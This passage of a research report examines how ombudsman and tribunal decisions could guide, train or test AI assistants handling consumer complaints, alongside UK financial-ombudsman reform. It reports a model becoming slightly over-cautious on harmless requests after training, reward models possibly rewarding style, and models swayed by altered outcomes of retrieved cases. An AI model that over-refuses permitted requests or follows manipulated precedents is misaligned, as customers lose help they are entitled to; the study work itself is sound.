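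The results depend heavily on who lists the factors. Suppose a bereaved customer had missed three payments before the death. If the person preparing the data treats this only as the lack of a clean record, the son's case settles hers in her favour, because the ombudsman there did not rely on the clean record. If they list the missed payments as a factor for the lender, the son's case no longer settles hers. The basic model also treats factors as either present or absent, although a death last week seems to matter more than one eleven months ago. Someone also has to decide whether the death of a cousin counts as a bereavement, which is the same problem Hart raised about what counts as a vehicle in the park.

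Ombudsman decisions require a further adjustment, because rejecting a complaint does not mean that a refund would have been wrong. An assistant could refund the fee in the brother's case, and in any future case like the daughter's, without contradicting any ombudsman, though the lender may not want to pay for that many refunds. A developer who used Horty's model would also hold the assistant to a stricter standard of consistency than ombudsmen are held to.

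### The complaint that the ombudsman acts as a regulator

Firms' more basic objection to being guided by cases is that the wrong body ends up making the rules. In the UK House of Lords debate on the Financial Services and Markets Bill in June 2026, the minister said that the ombudsman service was acting as a "quasi-regulator" in a small but significant minority of cases. He meant that its decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms, when it was supposed only to resolve individual complaints. An official statement on the *Financial Ombudsman Service* page of the website Parallel Parliament similarly says that the service was never intended to create binding precedents or new rules.

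The FCA's guidance on handling complaints is part of the reason this happens. It lists factors that firms may take into account, in provisions the industry calls the "read-across rules". According to HM Treasury, firms told the FCA that the guidance can make a single ombudsman decision look like a binding expectation. A standard could then spread through the industry without the consultation the FCA carries out before making a rule. Berkeley Burke had made much the same argument in court in 2018 and lost.

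The firms have a point, because the ombudsman in a pension case hears from one customer and one firm, and nobody asks the rest of the industry what a new standard would cost. But the service probably can't avoid the problem entirely while it publishes its reasons, since a sensible firm that reads why a competitor lost will change its own behaviour, whatever the decision's formal status.

The government consulted on reforms between July and October 2025 and received 601 responses from firms, trade associations, consumer groups, academics, individuals and other ombudsmen. Most respondents broadly supported bringing the fair and reasonable test closer to the FCA's rules. Some consumer groups doubted that the existing test caused enough problems to justify the change, and worried that ombudsmen would find it harder to respond to individual circumstances.

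### What the government decided in March 2026

The central decision was that an ombudsman will have to treat conduct that complies with the relevant FCA rules as fair. This applies separately to each part of a complaint. If a lender followed the FCA's rules on explaining its charges, the ombudsman could not find that explanation unfair. The ombudsman could still consider how the lender responded to the widow's letter if no rule covered that.

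Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026) describes the bill the government introduced in May. Under the bill, a customer could win only if the firm broke an FCA rule that applied, or if no rule applied and the firm's conduct was not fair and reasonable in all the circumstances. Today an ombudsman can also find against a firm that followed every applicable rule.

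Ombudsmen would have to read each rule in line with the FCA's purpose in making it, using its guidance and policy statements. Where an FCA rule reflects a statute, the ombudsman would judge the firm's conduct by the rule. Where the law covers something that FCA rules do not, the ombudsman could still take the law into account.

If an ombudsman service thought a rule was ambiguous and needed the answer to deal with complaints, it would have to ask the FCA what the rule means. The FCA would have 30 days to respond, although on complicated issues it might at first say only that it was looking further. Either party could ask the service to refer a question, but the service would decide, and neither party could appeal its decision. The service would also have to refer issues that might affect many other customers or firms. Simmons & Simmons note that the FCA could tell the service to put a complaint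 on hold until the regulatory position was clear.

This is a practical response to Hart's problem. When a rule does not clearly cover a case, the body that wrote it decides what it should mean, so the ombudsman does not have to guess. However, the FCA would often be interpreting the rule after the conduct in question. The government has said that ombudsmen must not apply today's rules to past conduct, but an FCA interpretation issued in 2028 could still determine whether a firm broke an ambiguous rule in 2024. Each interpretation would also guide later complaints. HM Treasury expects many referrals at first and fewer as the FCA resolves the ambiguities, which suggests that the FCA will gradually build its own set of precedents.

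Respondents worried mainly that referrals might make customers wait longer for a decision, and that firms would probably make better use of the procedure because they know the rules better. Some firms wanted to go further and have a right to appeal ombudsmen's decisions. The government refused, saying appeals would conflict with a quick and cheap service.

The reform also addresses conflicts between decisions. At present, each ombudsman decides cases on their own authority. The bill would make a single office-holder, the Financial Ombudsman, responsible for all cases, with the power to delegate the work to staff. Some respondents pointed out that one person could not be involved in every decision. The effect on consistency will therefore depend mostly on the guidance and checks the Financial Ombudsman puts in place.

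### Reports that combine rules with examples

The government also wants the FCA and the ombudsman service to publish regular thematic reports together. Each would use real cases to explain how the service approaches a type of complaint and how the FCA's standards apply to it. The service will keep publishing individual decisions for now, but HM Treasury says that firms and consumers should rely on the thematic reports, rather than the database of decisions, as a guide to the service's approach.

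That advice complicates using the database to guide AI. Thematic reports would be shorter, easier to check and less likely to contain contradictions, and a developer might find them more useful than thousands of raw decisions. But they would leave out most cases, including the unusual ones where written rules help least. Because the FCA is a joint author, the reports may also contain little about conduct that was within the rules but still unfair.

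The Financial Ombudsman Service already explains some of its rules with examples. Its August 2026 policy statement covers when the service should dismiss a complaint because a joint account holder has not agreed to it. In one example, Mr M wants a refund of the premiums on a life insurance policy he holds with his former partner, who does not reply to letters. The service would dismiss his complaint because a refund would mean cancelling the policy, and the partner might lose cover. In another, Miss B says her partner forced her to take out a joint loan. The service would investigate her complaint without involving the partner, partly because it could offer remedies that do not affect the partner's position.

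The service changes one fact to test whether abuse makes the difference. Even if Mr M's partner had abused him, the service would probably still not go ahead, because the remedy he wants would affect the other person's legal rights and finances. Neither a bare rule about consent nor either example alone would have made this clear. Developers writing a specification could do the same by giving a rule, two contrasting cases, and a variation that shows which fact matters.

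A new rule allows the service to dismiss complaints for "other compelling reasons" and comes with six examples. The consultation asked whether these should become separate rules. Most respondents preferred to keep them as guidance, and the service did so. Some warned against applying the examples mechanically or treating the list as complete. The service also removed the word "material" from an example about customers who have suffered no material financial loss, because a loss that is trivial to one person may be serious for another.

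### Broad principles and the discretion that remains

How much the reform changes depends largely on what counts as a relevant rule. This is hardest to settle for the Principles for Businesses and for the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Deciding whether a lender met the Consumer Duty when it refused to refund the widow's £12 is almost the same as deciding whether the refusal was fair. If the Duty counts fully as a rule, ombudsmen would keep much of their discretion, but they would have to exercise it in line with the FCA's view of the Duty's purpose.

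Some respondents raised this problem, and the government recognised that broad rules are different in nature. It plans to take a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or have ombudsmen deal with them differently. HM Treasury says the power is particularly relevant to the Principles and the Consumer Duty, but leaves open how the government would use it.

The decision against Berkeley Burke, discussed earlier, rested on Principles 2 and 6. A similar complaint could still succeed if those Principles count as relevant rules. Otherwise, the result might depend on whether some detailed rule covered the provider's conduct. The finding that the Booths should have had advance notice has firmer support, because it also rested on the FCA's rule about acting in the client's best interests.

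Mr McCulloch's family won even though the law and the regulator's guidance supported Aviva. Under the new test they would be in a much weaker position, because if Aviva had complied with the relevant FCA rules on rejecting claims, an ombudsman would have to find that it had acted fairly on that point. The bill is aimed at decisions like this, which are also the most likely to contain fair-dealing norms that do not appear in any rule.

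Ombudsmen would keep their full discretion where no FCA rule applies. The government's example is "some more straightforward maladministration complaints", which presumably include lost paperwork and muddled correspondence. These cases could still be useful for an AI assistant, since much of customer service involves such problems. But they would seldom involve the harder situation where a firm follows the rules and still treats someone badly.

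### The objections of consumer groups

Consumer groups accept that the system has faults but mostly deny that it needs a new test. In its *Response to the HMT consultation on a review of the Financial Ombudsman* (October 2025), the consumer association Which? told the Treasury that the existing framework already made several of the government's aims possible. It wanted the FCA and the ombudsman service to use their current powers better, work together in new areas and be more open about how they do so.

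Which? hardened its position as the reforms advanced. In its *Response to the joint FCA/FOS consultation on modernising the redress system* (2026), it advised the two bodies to wait until Parliament had changed the law, and warned that some of the proposals might exceed the service's power to make procedural rules. After the service announced its own changes in August, Which? called the bill the greatest threat to the ombudsman's independence and effectiveness in its 25-year history, and argued that the changes showed the legislation was unnecessary.

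Others object to the new test in principle. Lord Sikka, in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, argued that ombudsmen would have to find for firms that "ticked the right boxes", even if they had acted unfairly. He thought this especially wrong because the service exists to help ordinary people in disputes with very large companies. The Centre for Responsible Credit's *The Financial Services Bill* regards the clause as overturning how the ombudsman has decided complaints since the service began.

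Lord Sikka's criticism is strongest if the test ends up relying on detailed rules, because a firm can more easily tick a box for sending a letter on time than for delivering a good outcome. If the Consumer Duty remains within the test, his objection is weaker, but firms also get less of the certainty the government has promised them. The government has not yet shown that it can give firms predictable results while letting ombudsmen respond fully to individual circumstances.

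AI developers face a milder form of the same trade-off. An AI assistant that always follows a detailed rule is predictable, and its developer can defend each answer by citing the rule. But the developer could keep the rules and also have the assistant consider past cases when deciding whether to do more for the customer than the rules require.

### What has changed so far

The test in the 2000 Act is still in force. The ombudsman service has changed its own rule, DISP 3.6.4R, to make clear that ombudsmen judge firms by the standards relevant at the time of the events. The change took effect on 1 October 2026 and applies to complaints already in progress. The service says it clarifies existing practice and will not alter outcomes, and respondents from all sides generally accepted it.

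A second proposal would have removed good industry practice from the list of things ombudsmen consider. Many firms supported this because they wanted decisions to rest on formal rules. Consumer groups and charities objected that written rules may not yet cover new harms, such as emerging frauds, and that vulnerable customers could suffer most. The service decided to keep good industry practice on the list for now and wait for Parliament.

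The government introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. The Lords amended it in September and sent it to the Commons on 15 September, according to UK Parliament's list of bill papers. In late November, a committee of MPs was examining it and had received written evidence from organisations including Which?, Citizens Advice, Barclays and the Association of British Insurers. On 27 November, the bill still had to go through report stage and third reading in the Commons, and the two Houses would then have to agree on a final text. After the bill becomes law, most of its provisions will take effect only when the Treasury decides.

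### The value of older decisions

If the bill passes in roughly its present form, some older decisions will become poor guides to what an ombudsman would do. In terms of Horty's model, Parliament would rank compliance with a relevant FCA rule above every factor in the customer's favour. This would reverse the ranking in any past decision that went the other way. A model trained to predict outcomes from the existing database would overestimate how often customers win against firms that followed the rules.

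Decisions in which ombudsmen went beyond the rules could still be good evidence of fair dealing. The bill would change when a firm has to pay compensation, but it would not show that those ombudsmen were wrong about how the firm should have behaved. Firms have mainly complained that they learned of a standard only after they had acted, which does not apply to a developer who adopts the standard in advance. A lender that only wants its assistant to avoid losing complaints should give these decisions little weight, but one that wants the assistant to treat people well has reason to keep them. They may also become harder to replace, since later ombudsmen will have fewer occasions to explain why conduct within the rules was unfair.

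A developer would therefore need to label each decision with the date of the events, the rules that applied at the time, and whether the ombudsman thought the firm had followed them. The database's listings give only the date of the decision, which may come years after the events, so the developer would have to get most of this information from the decision's text. Some decisions will not settle whether the firm broke a rule, because an ombudsman who could uphold a complaint on general grounds of fairness did not always need to decide that.

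## How can decisions be turned into guidance or training data for a model?

A developer can write principles based on many decisions, have a lender's AI assistant look up similar decisions as it works, or train a model on them. All three work better if somebody prepares the decisions first.

### Preparing the decisions

The developer first chooses which decisions to collect. For a lender's assistant, decisions about loans, credit cards and overdrafts are obvious choices, but one about an insurer that treated a widow badly may be just as useful. The developer also needs to limit the number of decisions on mass complaints. Very many people complained about payment protection insurance in much the same terms, and a model trained on every such decision would learn a lot about that product and comparatively little about anything else.

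The next step is to separate the facts from the reasoning and the outcome. Splitting the Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions at their headings helps but is not enough. In the Booths' case, for example, the ombudsman inferred the start date of the contract terms in his reasoning. The background section may also report the investigator's conclusion. Ombudsmen in 2010/11 usually agreed with the first-stage handler, so a model given the investigator's view could get most outcomes right without assessing fairness. The developer should therefore add the ombudsman's factual findings to the facts and remove the investigator's opinion.

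Each decision needs tags for the date of the events, the rules that applied, the product and, if the complaint failed, the reason. A complaint can fail because the ombudsman thinks the firm behaved fairly, or because the ombudsman is not persuaded that events happened as the customer described. The database marks both kinds as not upheld, but a complaint that failed for lack of evidence is no guide to what is fair.

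Removing superseded decisions takes some judgement. A court may have quashed a decision, or the regulator may have replaced the rules behind it. But some decisions are only partly out of date, such as the one about the Booths, which used a faulty compensation method. Others are out of date only for some purposes, such as those that the current bill would stop ombudsmen from making. Marking such decisions is probably safer than deleting them.

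Automatic cleaning is risky for a similar reason. Some systems that reason from stored cases delete any case whose closest neighbours had a different outcome. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions this practice as one way to maintain such a store. In a store of late-fee cases, it could delete a carefully reasoned refusal just because most similar customers got refunds.

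Finally, the developer has to turn a ruling on past conduct into advice on what to do next, which changes the decision's meaning more than any other step.

### One late-fee decision, before and after

In an invented decision, Mr T had held a credit card for six years without missing a payment. His mother died on 2 March 2024, he missed the payment due on 20 March, and the lender charged him £12. On 4 April he phoned, explained what had happened and offered to send the death certificate. The adviser told him the fee was correct and ended the call. An investigator thought the lender should refund the fee, the lender disagreed, and the complaint went to an ombudsman, who upheld it in January 2025. After preparation, the decision might look like this.

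| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Product and dates | Credit card; events of March and April 2024; decision of January 2025 |
| Governing rules | Contract term allowing the fee; Consumer Duty |
| Facts | Customer's mother died 18 days before the payment date; no missed payments in six years; customer explained and offered proof; adviser refused without asking anything |
| Reasons | The lender could charge the fee, but once it knew of the death it should have considered his circumstances |
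| Outcome | Upheld; lender to refund £12 and pay £75 for distress |
| Advice for next time | If a customer with a good record says that a recent death in the close family caused a missed payment, offer to refund the fee |

The advice leaves out the £75 because that sum compensated Mr T for the refusal and the months of argument that followed, and an assistant that refunds the fee at once causes neither. If a developer copied the whole remedy, the assistant would pay compensation to people it had treated well.

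The advice also goes further than the ombudsman, who said that the lender should have considered Mr T's circumstances, not that every such customer should get a refund. "Ask about the customer's circumstances before deciding" would be closer to her words, but it would not tell the assistant what to do once it had asked. The assistant may also have only the customer's word, whereas Mr T offered a death certificate. For £12 it probably makes sense to believe the customer, but that is the developer's judgement and the record should label it as such.

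If the ombudsman had rejected Mr T's complaint because she thought the lender had been fair, the entry in the last row could only be that the assistant is allowed to keep the fee.

### Who should label the facts

There is good evidence that software would apply a harsher standard than people do if it judged whether a firm behaved unfairly from factual tags that annotators filled in for each decision.

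In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The dog code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. Twenty people ticked the features they saw in each item without seeing the code, and the researchers counted the item as a violation for anyone who ticked at least one. Another twenty people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

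The labels from people who only described features implied more violations than the labels from people who judged whether somebody had broken a rule, which suggests that judging involves more than spotting features and applying the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the describers about the setting, such as that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces, did not close the gap. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to report the feature when they were also judging whether somebody had broken a rule.

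Models trained on the descriptive labels inherited the difference. In all four settings they found violations more often than human judges did.

The outcome of an ombudsman's decision is a label that records a judgement by someone who knew the standard and knew that a finding of unfairness would have consequences for the firm. The same person set out the facts with that in mind. Annotators who tag the decisions later may not be thinking about the standard or the consequences. Suppose they mark whether each customer was "vulnerable" and each reply "dismissive", and a program treats any dismissive reply to a vulnerable customer as unfair. The program would probably find against firms more often than ombudsmen do. A rule such as "no refunds for habitual late payers" could instead be too harsh on customers.

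The experiment used crowd workers and invented codes, so the size of the gap for trained ombudsmen is unknown. Developers can still apply its practical lesson fairly easily by training on the ombudsman's own conclusion, taking the factors from the ombudsman's reasons where possible, and telling annotators what their tags are for, although telling them does not solve the problem by itself.

### Distilling decisions into written principles

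A developer can turn all the prepared decisions on one topic, such as late fees after a bereavement, into about a page of guidance that cites them. The guidance can go straight into a specification, and people can read and correct it.

Lawyers already turn decisions into guidance by hand. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, appoints panels to decide disputes over internet domain names, mostly complaints that somebody registered a brand's name in bad faith. It has handled more than 80,000 such cases and summarises the panels' views in a guide, the WIPO Overview. The latest version, 3.1, came out in 2026 and cites over 1,400 decisions by nearly 300 panelists.

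The Overview is arranged as a list of questions. One is what a company must show if it relies on an unregistered trademark. The answer gives a general test (consumers must associate the name with the company's goods or services), lists useful evidence such as sales figures, advertising and surveys, and says that bare assertions will not normally be enough. To write these answers, WIPO reviewed thousands of decisions, discussed the results at meetings of panelists, and got informal comments from some of the most experienced ones. Version 2.0 took a year and a half, according to O'Raghallaigh in *The domain-dispute bible updated*. That version set out the competing positions where panels had not reached a consensus, which seems a good model for guidance on ombudsman decisions too.

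Neither the Overview nor earlier decisions strictly bind a panel, but nearly every decision now cites the Overview. This makes results more predictable, but it also makes mistakes harder to detect, because when panels follow the Overview, their decisions then look like evidence for it.

The domain-name industry has complained about a similar problem. Version 2.0 of WIPO's guide discussed "retroactive bad faith", a theory under which someone who registered a name innocently could lose it because of how they used it later. WIPO dropped the theory from version 3.0. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the change in a statement carried by CircleID (2017) and said the earlier guide had given the theory undeserved legitimacy. The association had an interest in the matter, but a summary that many people rely on can turn a disputed view into an accepted one,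 and an AI assistant would apply the summary far more often than any panel could.

A language model could draft such a guide in much less than a year and a half. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied a related method, in which a model looks at many choices between pairs of answers and writes a short list of principles to explain them. When the researchers applied the same principles with a model as the judge and then by majority vote among the principles, the results agreed only 73% of the time. The lists also differed depending on which model wrote them, with 73% agreement between models and 81% within a single model.

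Ombudsman decisions avoid part of this problem because, unlike records of people's choices, they state reasons. But useful guidance also has to specify which reason outweighs the others in which circumstances, and Horty's model of precedent is one way to record that.

### Looking up similar cases

Retrieval, in which the assistant reads the most similar decisions before it answers, belongs to an older field called case-based reasoning. The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the field's four steps as retrieving similar cases, reusing what they contain, revising the solution to fit the new problem, and retaining the result for future use. A lender should be careful with the fourth step, because an assistant that saved its own answers alongside the ombudsmen's would soon be following precedents that no independent person had checked.

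*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) is an early test of whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules. The method first finds the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the outcomes of the precedents determine the new decision. The person or model therefore judges only which cases are similar and does not decide the new case directly.

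Chen and Zhang tried this on two tasks. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate, on a five-point scale, how toxic two groups with different experience of online abuse would find social media posts. They recruited 95 people from these communities and groups, and compared the results with those of people and models working from written guidelines. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided.

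In four of the five groups, people and language models were both significantly more accurate with past cases than with guidelines, people by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points and models by 20.8 to 32.9. The exception was AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its gains of 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for models were not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous posts left less for past cases to clarify.

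Precedents often helped only when people had to follow them. After choosing precedents, people also gave their own decision, which did not have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines. In AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and free decisions beat those based on guidelines by 20 points.

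Ombudsman decisions would be harder to use in this way than Reddit comments, which are short and have only two possible outcomes. A decision may run to six pages and depend on one detail. A search by overall similarity might match the widow's message with life insurance disputes because they also mention a husband's death. The tags from the preparation stage would help, since the software could search for late fees and bereavement separately. Treating ombudsman decisions as binding precedents would also give them more force than the Financial Ombudsman Service itself does.

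More recent work gives reasons for caution. Yao and colleagues wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased policies from nine real companies and agencies, and picked 65 that were close calls. They then showed a model three past cases with each request and changed either the facts or the recorded outcomes of those cases.

In one example, the hot water in a rented apartment runs out after ten minutes of showering, and the guest wants a refund from Airbnb. Without past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. The researchers then added three past cases with similar but clearly weaker claims, including one where the shower head sprayed to one side. The model never approved the guest's request when these claims were recorded as having failed, and approved it every time when they were recorded as having succeeded.

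Across all the requests, switching the recorded outcomes from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might contain errors and that the written policy should determine the outcome reduced the effect to about 22 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models tested also followed the recorded outcomes, but the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not.

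The facts of the past cases also affected the models' decisions, but in the opposite direction. With the outcomes hidden, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong claims than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, getting only ten minutes of hot water seemed a minor inconvenience compared with having no water at all. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the models used the strong claims to identify what the request lacked or raised their standards by comparison.

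Many ombudsman decisions concern much more serious treatment than a £12 fee. An assistant that had just read about a bank chasing a widow for months could easily conclude that a complaint about such a fee was trivial.

Even correctly recorded cases did not always help. The researchers had three people decide 40 of the requests from the written policies alone. Adding retrieved cases with the right outcomes lowered the strongest models' agreement with these people, by about 20 points for Opus and 15 for Sol. This seems to conflict with Chen and Zhang's results, but the two studies measured different things. Reddit moderators follow habits that their guidelines only partly describe, so past cases contain information that the rules lack. In the refund study, the written policy was the authority, and a capable model could already apply it well.

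Fair dealing beyond the rules is more like the Reddit tasks in this respect, which is a reason to expect past cases to help. But Yao and colleagues wrote their own cases and chose near-copies of each request, and nobody has shown how large either effect would be with real ombudsman decisions. A developer could measure this by repeating the experiment with its own store of decisions, swapping outcomes and facts to see which changes affect the assistant's answers.

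### Filling gaps in the record

Some customers will have problems unlike anything in the database, however good the search is. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a collection of cases where few exist, using legal advice as an example.

The researchers began with 33 questions that people might put to an AI system, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should cover. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops and discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer with specific facts. The researchers mainly wanted to learn which details affected the experts' judgement. For the game company, these included whether children played its games and whether its advertisers also collected data.

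The language model GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the questions that varied one such detail at a time. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be, and fix any versions that make no sense. The paper describes this procedure with examples but does not test whether a model that uses the collection gives better answers.

Ombudsman decisions could replace the Reddit questions as a starting point, with the advantage that an ombudsman has already judged each case. A model could produce versions of Mr T's case in which the person who died was a cousin, the death was 14 months earlier, or Mr T had missed three payments before. The written rule in the bereavement example failed to settle these same variations. No ombudsman has ruled on them either, so experts or members of the public would have to judge them without hearing from both sides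 of a real dispute. The collection should state the source of each judgement.

Later projects have mostly used cases to help people decide what they want from a model. *PolicyPad* (2025) presents a system in which experts write a policy for a language model together and test it on scenarios as they go. In *Botender* (2025), members of an online community use concrete cases to discuss and revise how their bot should behave. A lender's complaints staff could do much the same, using published decisions as the cases.

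### Training on the decisions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The developer supplies requests paired with good responses, and the fine-tuned model no longer needs to look anything up.

What the model learns depends on how the developer writes the pairs. If the request contains the facts of Mr T's complaint and the response is the ombudsman's decision, the model learns to write decisions. If the request is Mr T's explanation to the lender and the response is the reply he should have received, the model learns to deal with customers. The second approach is closer to what the lender needs, but somebody has to write the reply, because an ombudsman normally says what the firm should have done and leaves the wording to the firm.

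Developers can also use the decisions to train a reward model, the scoring model used in training with human feedback. This requires pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. When a complaint was upheld, the firm's actual reply makes a good rejected response. A complaint that failed is less helpful, because a refund might also have been fair and there may be nothing to reject. If developers use only upheld complaints, the preferred response will nearly always give the customer more, and the model may learn to give in to everybody. One remedy is to add pairs in which both responses decline the request but only one does so honestly and kindly.

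It also tends to be hard to tell what a reward model is rewarding. It might score a reply highly because the reply sounds like an ombudsman. To address this concern, *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal answer separate scores for its style, its elements (such as the facts, the statutes and the decision) and its chain of reasoning. Training against each score improved the corresponding quality. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns a written constitution into a checklist whose items have adjustable weights. In its experiments, changing one weight mostly changed only the intended behaviour. With a checklist based on ombudsmen's reasons, a lender whose assistant gave refunds too freely could find the item responsible and reduce its weight.

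Some evidence suggests that cases can be better training material than detailed rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B, to refuse harmful requests. They trained one version of each model on 500 examples whose reasoning cited detailed safety rules, and another on examples whose reasoning relied on a few simple rules and some illustrative cases. The versions trained on detailed rules complied with 1.8% and 2.9% of harmful requests, while both versions trained on simple rules and cases complied with 0.3%.

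Imitating these examples made the models somewhat too cautious. LLaMA answered 88.0% of a set of harmless requests before training and 85.2% after. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward for good answers. The figure rose to 89.1%.

In that experiment, the model's reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, +1 for refusing with reasons, and 0 for refusing without any. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were good, because they had found that reasons given with a correct refusal were usually sound. That shortcut would not work for late fees, because a lender's assistant has to say yes to some customers and no to others, whereas every request in the training set was harmful and refusing was always right. The illustrative cases also came from the researchers or the model, and no independent body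 had decided them.

Training is also hard to undo. If Parliament changes the fair and reasonable test, a developer that uses retrieval can relabel or remove the affected decisions in its store. A developer that trained on them would have to train the model again, and might struggle to tell how much the old decisions still influenced the model's answers.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

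The American Arbitration Association administers arbitrations, in which the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute. It has used its past decisions to build an AI arbitrator, available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes a system trained on the association's construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and refined with examples labelled by experts. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) puts the number of awards at over 1,500.

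It is unclear what "trained" means here. It might mean fine-tuning, but Bloomberg Law also mentions "legal prompts", so the awards may have served partly as material for writing the system's instructions. The association says starting with a narrow type of case allowed it to test the system's accuracy, but the announcement includes no figures. The system is therefore good evidence that an institution will use its past decisions this way, but much weaker evidence of how well any particular method works.

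Its task is also easier in some ways than a customer service assistant's. The parties have chosen to use the system and have sent in their documents, and it only drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The lender's assistant would act for one of the parties, often with nobody checking its answer before the customer reads it.

The lender could still copy one step of the association's procedure. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, both parties confirm that the system has summarised their submissions correctly before it analyses the evidence and drafts the award. An assistant could likewise tell the widow what it has understood about her husband's death and the missed payment, and ask whether that is right, before it looks for similar cases or decides about the £12.

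## Can decisions test whether a model deals fairly?

A model may predict an ombudsman's ruling without having sound reasons for its answer, and it may still treat customers unfairly when it works for a lender. A test should therefore measure prediction, reasoning and fair treatment separately.

The invented example of Mr T, who complains about a £12 late fee after his mother's death, shows how a model can have one of these abilities without another. One model might predict that he would win only because complaints that mention a death tend to succeed. Another might explain precisely why the lender's refusal was unfair, but still refuse the refund because the lender has told it to protect fee income. A model that refunded every fee would treat Mr T well but would predict poorly which complaints ombudsmen reject.

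Researchers have mostly measured prediction.

### Predicting employment tribunal rulings

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) collects 19,090 judgments from UK employment tribunals from 2011 to 2023. GPT-4 Turbo extracted the facts, the claims and the outcome of each case. The researchers then asked several models to predict from the facts and claims alone whether the employee won, lost, partly won or got some other result. They tested the models on 1,371 cases whose outcomes a legal expert had labelled after reading the full judgments.

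The researchers used the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses cases with a given outcome and when it predicts that outcome wrongly. T5, a small language model they trained on the data, scored 0.564. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no such training, scored at most 0.551 and 0.550. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law averaged 0.672, although they agreed only moderately with each other. Much of the difficulty was in distinguishing full wins from partial ones. When the researchers counted both as wins, the students scored 0.810.

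These model scores are old. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 and then GPT-6, and *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) reports much better results from Google's open model Gemma-4, using 13,937 cases from the same collection. With a purpose-built classifier added, Gemma-4 scored 0.756 on the kind of average that Xie and colleagues used, and 0.652 when each of the four outcomes counted equally. The test cases were different, so the comparison with the PhD students is rough, but the best models now probably predict these rulings better than the students did.

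Part of the improvement came from telling the model who the judge was. In a simpler version of the system, adding the judge's identity to the prompt raised the equally weighted score from 0.572 to 0.601. The best model's predictions also shifted when Sójka and colleagues changed the judge but kept the facts of a case. Knowing the judge is useful for predicting how a case will end, but it doesn't help a lender's assistant, because what a customer deserves should not depend on who would have heard the complaint.

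### Clues in the wording

Judges write their judgments after they have decided, and the wording often reveals the result. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much this wording helps a model predict the result. They split 13,253 tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims, since one judgment may decide several. A simple model that used only three-word phrases from short summaries of the cases scored 0.623, with each outcome counting equally. Legal experts given the same summaries scored about 0.51.

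The researchers then had a language model pick out which of the simple model's 5,000 phrases seemed to reveal the result. It chose 200, including "claimant failed to". A new model that could see only those 200 phrases still scored 0.561, better than the experts, without having learned how to judge an employer's conduct.

When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, it scored 0.616, almost as high as before. They conclude that finished judgments still contain useful information once the obvious clues are gone. This is plausible, but subtler clues probably remain, because the judge also chose which facts to mention. The list of phrases is also rough. A law professor who checked 30 of the language model's classifications agreed with only 53% of them, and one listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a legal claim about unpaid wages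 than a clue to who won.

A cleaner approach is to use documents from before the decision. Watson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did this with European Court of Human Rights cases, and the models performed worse. This may be partly because early documents do not always contain everything the judges later relied on.

### Financial complaints and consumer courts

*Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (Tamura, 2026) uses 10,307 disputes between Japanese financial firms and their customers. ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, settles disputes out of court. The models were given a short account of each side's claims and predicted whether the dispute would end in a settlement. Tamura left out the summaries of the case and the decision because they often revealed the result. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on its own and 0.75 with five similar past disputes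 to read. LUKE, a smaller model that Tamura trained on the data, scored 0.73.

These scores are less impressive than they look. About 47% of the disputes settled, so a program that always predicted a settlement would get an F-score of about 0.64. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

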